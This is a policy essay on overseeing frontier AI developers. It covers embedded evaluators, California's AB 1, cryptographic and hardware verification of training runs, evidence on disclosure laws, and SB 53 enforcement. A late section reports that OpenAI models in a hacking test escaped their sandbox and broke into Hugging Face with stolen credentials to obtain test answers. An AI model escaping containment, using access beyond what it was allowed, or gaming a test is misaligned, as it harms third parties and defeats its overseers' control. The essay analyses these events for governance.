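Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Both have daily access, but the comparison is much weaker in other respects. A bank examiner works for a government, which can demand records and order changes, and the bank can't end the arrangement. Examiners also have established measures, such as the amount of capital a bank holds, whereas AI evaluators are still developing theirs. On the other hand, METR publishes its findings, while bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential.

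California's AB 1 would supply some of the missing authority. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, and the state's attorney general is a co-sponsor. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that the bill aims to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz summarises it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". The bill would also treat AI systems that improve themselves as a catastrophic risk, and includes provisions on emergency shutdowns, penalties and a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center.

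A legal duty would largely answer the objection about goodwill, because a company could no longer dismiss its evaluators after a bad report. Whether it prevents capture depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators. If each company chooses its own, evaluators who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. A state agency could instead assign evaluators and charge the companies a fee, much as developers will pay for New York's new AI office. The Legislature would also have to decide whether state officials can read material withheld from the public. If they can't, everyone except the company and its evaluators could still depend on a summary, even if the law made evaluators permanent.

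The bill's lower compute threshold could make staff shortages worse. If it covered ten companies and each needed a team of six, the work would take 60 people who understand frontier models well enough to find what the companies have missed. Most people with that knowledge already work for AI companies.

### Fixing a record without showing it

Technical verification aims to reveal less than an inspector would see. This could make agreements possible between rivals who would never accept a METR team, since Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal is that inspection catches cheating without exposing too much else. The simplest tool is a commitment, in which a developer publishes a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, of a record it keeps secret. For a training run, this could work as follows:

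1. The developer divides the run into 10,000 segments. For each one it saves the weights at the start and end, the training data and the settings.
2. It calculates a hash of each record. A common kind is 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second record with the same one.
3. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains.
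4. It publishes that last hash or gives it to an inspector. This commits it to all 10,000 records.
5. The inspector later chooses some segments at random. The developer supplies those records, along with about 14 hashes for each one to show that it belongs to the original set.

The developer must commit before it learns which segments the inspector will choose. Otherwise, it could prepare honest records for those segments and falsify the rest.

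A commitment made by hashing a record may not hide a secret that is easy to guess. Suppose the record contained only the run's training compute, between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations and rounded to two significant figures. There are about 270 possible values, so a competitor could hash them all and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the record before hashing it.

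Commitments could also help with redacted reports. If METR published a hash of its unredacted assessment, Anthropic could release the full text in two years, when the information would be less useful to competitors, and readers could confirm that nobody had altered it. Existing software can do this at almost no cost. But a hash proves only that a record hasn't changed, so a developer could still commit to a false one.

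### Rerunning a sample

To check whether the record is true, an inspector can rerun part of the training. Starting from the saved weights, the inspector uses the recorded data and settings to repeat a segment and compares the result with the weights at its end. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

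Suppose a developer falsified 2% of the segments and the inspector checks 150:

1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 95%.

The total number of segments hardly matters, so a sample of 150 would work about as well for a run with a million segments as for one with 10,000. Small amounts of cheating are much harder to find. If only 0.2% of the segments are false, a sample of 150 has just a 26% chance of including one, and the inspector would need to check roughly 1,500 segments to bring the chance back to 95%. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, a sample of 150 would miss it more than 98% of the time.

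Sampling therefore suits rules about the amount of training better than rules against backdoors. A developer would have to falsify many segments to hide a large amount of extra training, but it might need to conceal only a few hundred documents to hide a backdoor, and those could fit in one segment.

The calculation also assumes that every false segment fails the check. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so rerunning an honest segment may not reproduce it exactly. The inspector therefore has to allow small differences, and a dishonest developer might keep its falsified results within that margin. If a false segment failed only half the time, the chance of catching the developer in the first example would fall from 95% to 78%.

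Rerunning 150 of 10,000 segments takes 1.5% of the original computation, or about $4.5 million for a run that cost $300 million. Shorter segments would make each rerun cheaper but require the developer to save the weights more often. If one copy of the weights takes up 2 terabytes, 10,000 copies take up 20,000 terabytes.

The main drawback is that checking even one late segment could reveal the developer's most valuable secret, because the weights at the start of that segment are a nearly finished copy of the model. The inspector needs a way to do the calculation without being able to read or remove the inputs.

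### Secure hardware

Some chips can encrypt the data they are working on, so that even the owner of the data centre can't easily read it. They can also provide attestation, which is a statement of which program they are running, signed with a key that the manufacturer built in. A developer and an inspector could agree on a program that reruns the chosen segments and reports only "match" or "no match". The chip would run it on the encrypted records and sign the answer, and the inspector would never see the weights.

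The answer is only as trustworthy as the chip that computes it. Someone who controls the building may be able to tamper with the hardware, and a government may suspect that a chip from a rival country has a hidden weakness. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore proposes that states install simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, where they could run confidential checks.

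Even a perfect device reveals some information with each answer. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possible values, so an inspector who could keep asking whether compute exceeded a different figure each time would soon know the exact amount. The developer and the inspector would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance. The time or power that a calculation uses can also reveal something about it.

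Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and include rapid progress in algorithms, secret military uses of AI and developers who can train large models across many small data centres. This makes the forecast more believable, although nobody has yet built the full system and let a capable government attack it. Five years is also a long time to wait if, as METR estimates, Anthropic recently made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

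They are more pessimistic about weapons and other mobile devices that use AI. An inspector can visit a data centre repeatedly, but few armies would let a rival examine the software in their drones. For data centres, they suggest keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. Unlike attestation, it relies on mathematics and doesn't require anyone to trust a chip. The difficulty is the extra computation needed to produce the proof on top of the original calculation.

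Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a customer currently can't tell whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model. An evaluator has a similar problem, since the model it tested may not be the one the company later sells. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic thinks such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

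The provider commits to the model's weights and can then attach a proof to each answer. Anyone with the commitment can use the proof to check that those weights produced the answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 20 seconds to check.

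Producing the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use of the model. That is far too much for every answer, but a company could prove a random selection. If inspectors demanded proofs for one answer in 1,000, chosen after the company had given the answers, the company would need about 7–9% more computing.

FlashProve doesn't prove anything about training. If proofs of training had the same 72-fold overhead, which is only a guess, proving all of a $300 million run would cost more than $21 billion. Proving a sample of 150 of the run's 100,000 segments would cost about $32 million, and the inspector still wouldn't see any weights.

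The software isn't ready to settle a dispute between governments, or perhaps even between companies. The team used a proof assistant to check the protocol's mathematics but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the working code all match. A proof may also expose something about the model's design, because whoever checks it generally has to know what kind of calculation it covers. Anthropic treats model architecture as confidential enough to redact from METR's reports, so it might not want to reveal its architecture to a rival either.

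| Method | What it proves | What it still reveals | Cost | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody has changed the record since | Almost nothing, with a random string added | Very little, apart from storing the records | Usable now |
| Rerunning a sample | Widespread falsification is unlikely | Weights and data, to whoever reruns it | 1.5% of the run in the example | Possible in principle; needs a secure place and agreed tolerances |
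| Secure hardware | An approved program gave this answer | The answer, and perhaps clues from timing or power use | New devices and a jointly inspected data centre | A few years of serious work |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights produced this answer | Possibly the model's general design | 72–94 times ordinary use, for each answer proved | Prototype for answers, not for training |

All four methods apply only to computing that the developer declares. A company could prove that it ran its declared training honestly while training a second model on chips it never mentioned. Outside clues can expose a hidden data centre, but they are less useful when the secret run is hidden among thousands of legitimate jobs in a known one. An engineer might tell an assessor about the second run if the company lets the two talk.

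## Do disclosure rules change what developers do?

A developer can publish everything the law requires without changing how it behaves. The risks of disclosure are worth accepting only if somebody uses the information and the developer then behaves better. AI disclosure laws are too new to provide much evidence of whether this happens, but governments have required disclosure from restaurants and factories for decades.

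### Restaurant grades and toxic releases

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to post in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores then rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The study became a standard example of disclosure that works.

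The health result has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced, so illness there would probably have fallen anyway. Illness dropped just the same in other southern counties that hadn't changed their grading. The rise in inspection scores is weaker evidence, because an inspector who knows that a bad grade can ruin a business may mark more generously.

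The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires American factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Nationally, reported releases fell by almost half in about a decade, although other pollution rules also became stricter in those years.

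Some of the reported improvement may not have been real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measurements. The law lets a factory estimate its releases, so a new formula could lower the reported total without any change in actual emissions.

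*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) explains why results vary so much. Disclosure works when people receive information they can understand at the moment they need it and act on it, and when the organisation notices and responds. A letter grade in a restaurant window, for example, is easy to understand and reaches diners as they decide where to eat. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2014) argues that most mandated disclosures instead give ordinary people long documents about unfamiliar decisions, adding to the many disclosures they already ignore. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visits to software sellers' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

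Few chatbot users will read a system card, either, but AI disclosures can work through a much smaller audience than the consumer disclosures that mostly concern Ben-Shahar and Schneider. The share-price study suggests that investors and journalists can put pressure on a company even if its neighbours never read the register. For AI, the readers who matter are probably regulators, researchers, journalists and large business customers.

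### What the transparency index can measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing AI has to a long-term record of disclosure. Of its 100 questions, 34 cover the resources used to build a company's main model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover how people use it. A company gets a point for each adequate disclosure. Companies can prepare their own reports. Otherwise, the index's researchers gather public information, as they did for six of the 13 companies in 2025.

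The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Much of the rise came from a change in method, as the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Wan and colleagues say companies responded by making new information public on an average of 16.6 questions. So a request with no legal force got companies to disclose more, at least for a year. In 2025, only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

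The questions were harder in 2025, which makes the averages difficult to compare but doesn't easily explain why companies changed rank. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Meta lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI lost 14. IBM's score rose to 95, the highest so far, which shows a company can answer nearly all of the questions and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and isn't competing to build the most capable model.

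Wan and colleagues found five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in the middle of the ranking. They suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, public rankings can discourage extreme secrecy without producing much openness.

The index measures what companies disclose and reveals little about how they behave, since a company can earn a point by clearly describing a bad practice. The 2025 edition came out weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it can provide a baseline for studying the law's effects but can't measure them.

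### Safety frameworks under SB 53

Disclosure was already fairly common before SB 53, too. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were still voluntary. CSIS found that the state laws largely copied what the industry already did, so a full set of published frameworks in 2026 is weak evidence that the law changed what developers do.

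Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated more complete versions of their frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It also says the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes the decisions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that SB 53 gets companies to disclose what they intend to do without verifying that they do it.

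Readers can hold a company to its framework only if they notice when the company changes it. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' frameworks and compared successive versions from seven of the developers, one commitment at a time. For each material change, such as a narrower scope or a higher threshold, he asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it.

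Readers who relied on a company's own account of a revision usually wouldn't learn what had changed. The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64%) were either described only in general terms (134), for example as some requirements becoming less prescriptive, or left out altogether (118). Across all the revisions Zhu compared, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Readers of the companies' accounts would have missed 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

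SB 53 doesn't seem to have helped. Readers would have missed 60% of the changes in the three revisions companies finished before the law took effect, and 67% in the five that came after. A company can meet the law's duty to justify a material change by explaining why it revised the document, without listing what it revised. Zhu would make companies list each change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, which marks every edit in the text, would also work. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for its largest, which contained 86 material changes.

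xAI published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu examined. The last, in June 2026, contained 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened the framework. If SB 53 covered xAI, and those changes together amounted to a material modification, the company owed the public a justification. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, which leaves "material modification" undefined.

Language models did much of the coding for this study, and no other person independently checked Zhu's judgements. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change or only hinted at it. Eight revisions are also too few to show that SB 53 had no effect. But the share of changes that weakened a commitment was 78% before the law and 72% after it, so there is no sign yet that the threat of penalties made companies weaken their frameworks faster. Zhu did not count redactions, so his figures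 can't show how heavily developers used their right to redact.

### Alleged violations and small penalties

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but also called its wording "ambiguous".

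Outsiders could not have made such a specific accusation without a published framework and safety report to compare, which is a benefit of disclosure. However, the company used the vagueness of its own document as a defence. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had warned that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

The penalties for hiding information about training data are weaker still. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that California can seek up to $2,500 per violation under its unfair competition law, while an honest disclosure may expose a developer to a copyright or privacy lawsuit. A developer might rationally prefer to break the transparency rule. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, which equals the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations. A court might count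 a large number of violations, but a developer with something to hide would probably take the chance.

### Europe's first requests

The EU's AI Office can ask a company for information it left out. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler describes the office as very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. This account suggests that the approaching deadline made at least some companies prepare. The answers go to officials, so the public can't yet tell whether any company also changed how it tests or protects its models.

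The office may struggle to check what it receives. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR's 11-week study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. At that rate, the unit could run about 14 such studies at once if its staff did nothing else. That is enough to investigate a few serious doubts, but not to verify every claim from every developer.

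### Which duty would have revealed the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, so they broke into its systems with stolen credentials.

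Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI published its own account days later. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news article.

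A faster reporting deadline might not have achieved much, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it discovered its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If staff saw those signs, a different duty could have alerted officials before the attack.

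| Possible duty | When it would have applied | Would officials have known sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Report a harmful attack within 15 days of discovery | After Hugging Face contacted OpenAI | Probably not, since OpenAI published its account quickly |
| Report a harmful attack within 72 hours | At the same point | Perhaps by a few days |
| Report any escape from a test environment, even a harmless one | When staff noticed the first escape | Possibly by weeks, but only if staff recognised the signs |
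| Report plans for hacking tests without the usual filters | Before the test | They would have known of the danger, though not of the attack |

The third duty looks the most useful, because a harmless failure can warn of a serious one. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident leaves out most near misses. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's implementation, says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A reporting duty also works only if the company monitors its tests well enough to notice an escape, which is a matter of conduct rather than disclosure.

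The facts had large effects once they came out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI disclosed more rogue-agent activity around that time, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly be an attempt to hinder competitors.

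California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, though an unfair competition claim can also rest on a breach of another statute. Public information did lead to enforcement, but the first announcement came from the victim, not from a report that SB 53 required.

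### The incentive not to look

The lawsuit may also make developers less open. It uses OpenAI's own assurances about strict control and constant oversight against the company, so a cautious lawyer might advise others to say less. A company that looks carefully for failures and reports them honestly can also appear more dangerous than one that does neither. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from other developers doesn't mean they have had none.

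Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports. Even if that is right, a company can avoid reporting a bad result without lying by not running the test. In a made-up example, a safety test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw. Finding the flaw early would save the company $30 million, but publishing it would cost $25 million in lawsuits and lost sales.

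| | Expected gain from testing |
|---|---|
| Company can keep the result private | 10% × $30 million − $1 million = $2 million |
| Company must publish the result | 10% × ($30 million − $25 million) − $1 million = −$0.5 million |

A company that cares only about profit would run the test in the first case and skip it in the second. The duty to publish would then leave everyone, including the company, knowing less.

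A law can require the test. If skipping it carried a 20% chance of exposure and a $10 million penalty, the expected cost of skipping would be $2 million, and the company would do better to test and lose $0.5 million. But it might do better still with a weak test. If that test cost $200,000 and had only a 2% chance of finding the flaw, the expected loss would be $0.1 million. Required tests therefore need either a standard for how hard the tester must try or an outside tester with no reason to be lenient. SB 53 has neither, since it lets companies choose their own tests.

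Much of that 20% chance of exposure comes from whistleblowers, because employees are usually the only people who know that a company skipped a test or ran a weak one. SB 53 protects some of them, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team might be the first to see an agent using a machine it shouldn't be able to reach, and would be unsure whether the law covered a report about it. In August, the AI Office opened a confidential whistleblower channel for people who work with AI providers. Through it, the office could receive a warning like the ones OpenAI allegedly missed, even if the company hadn't yet decided that it had an incident.
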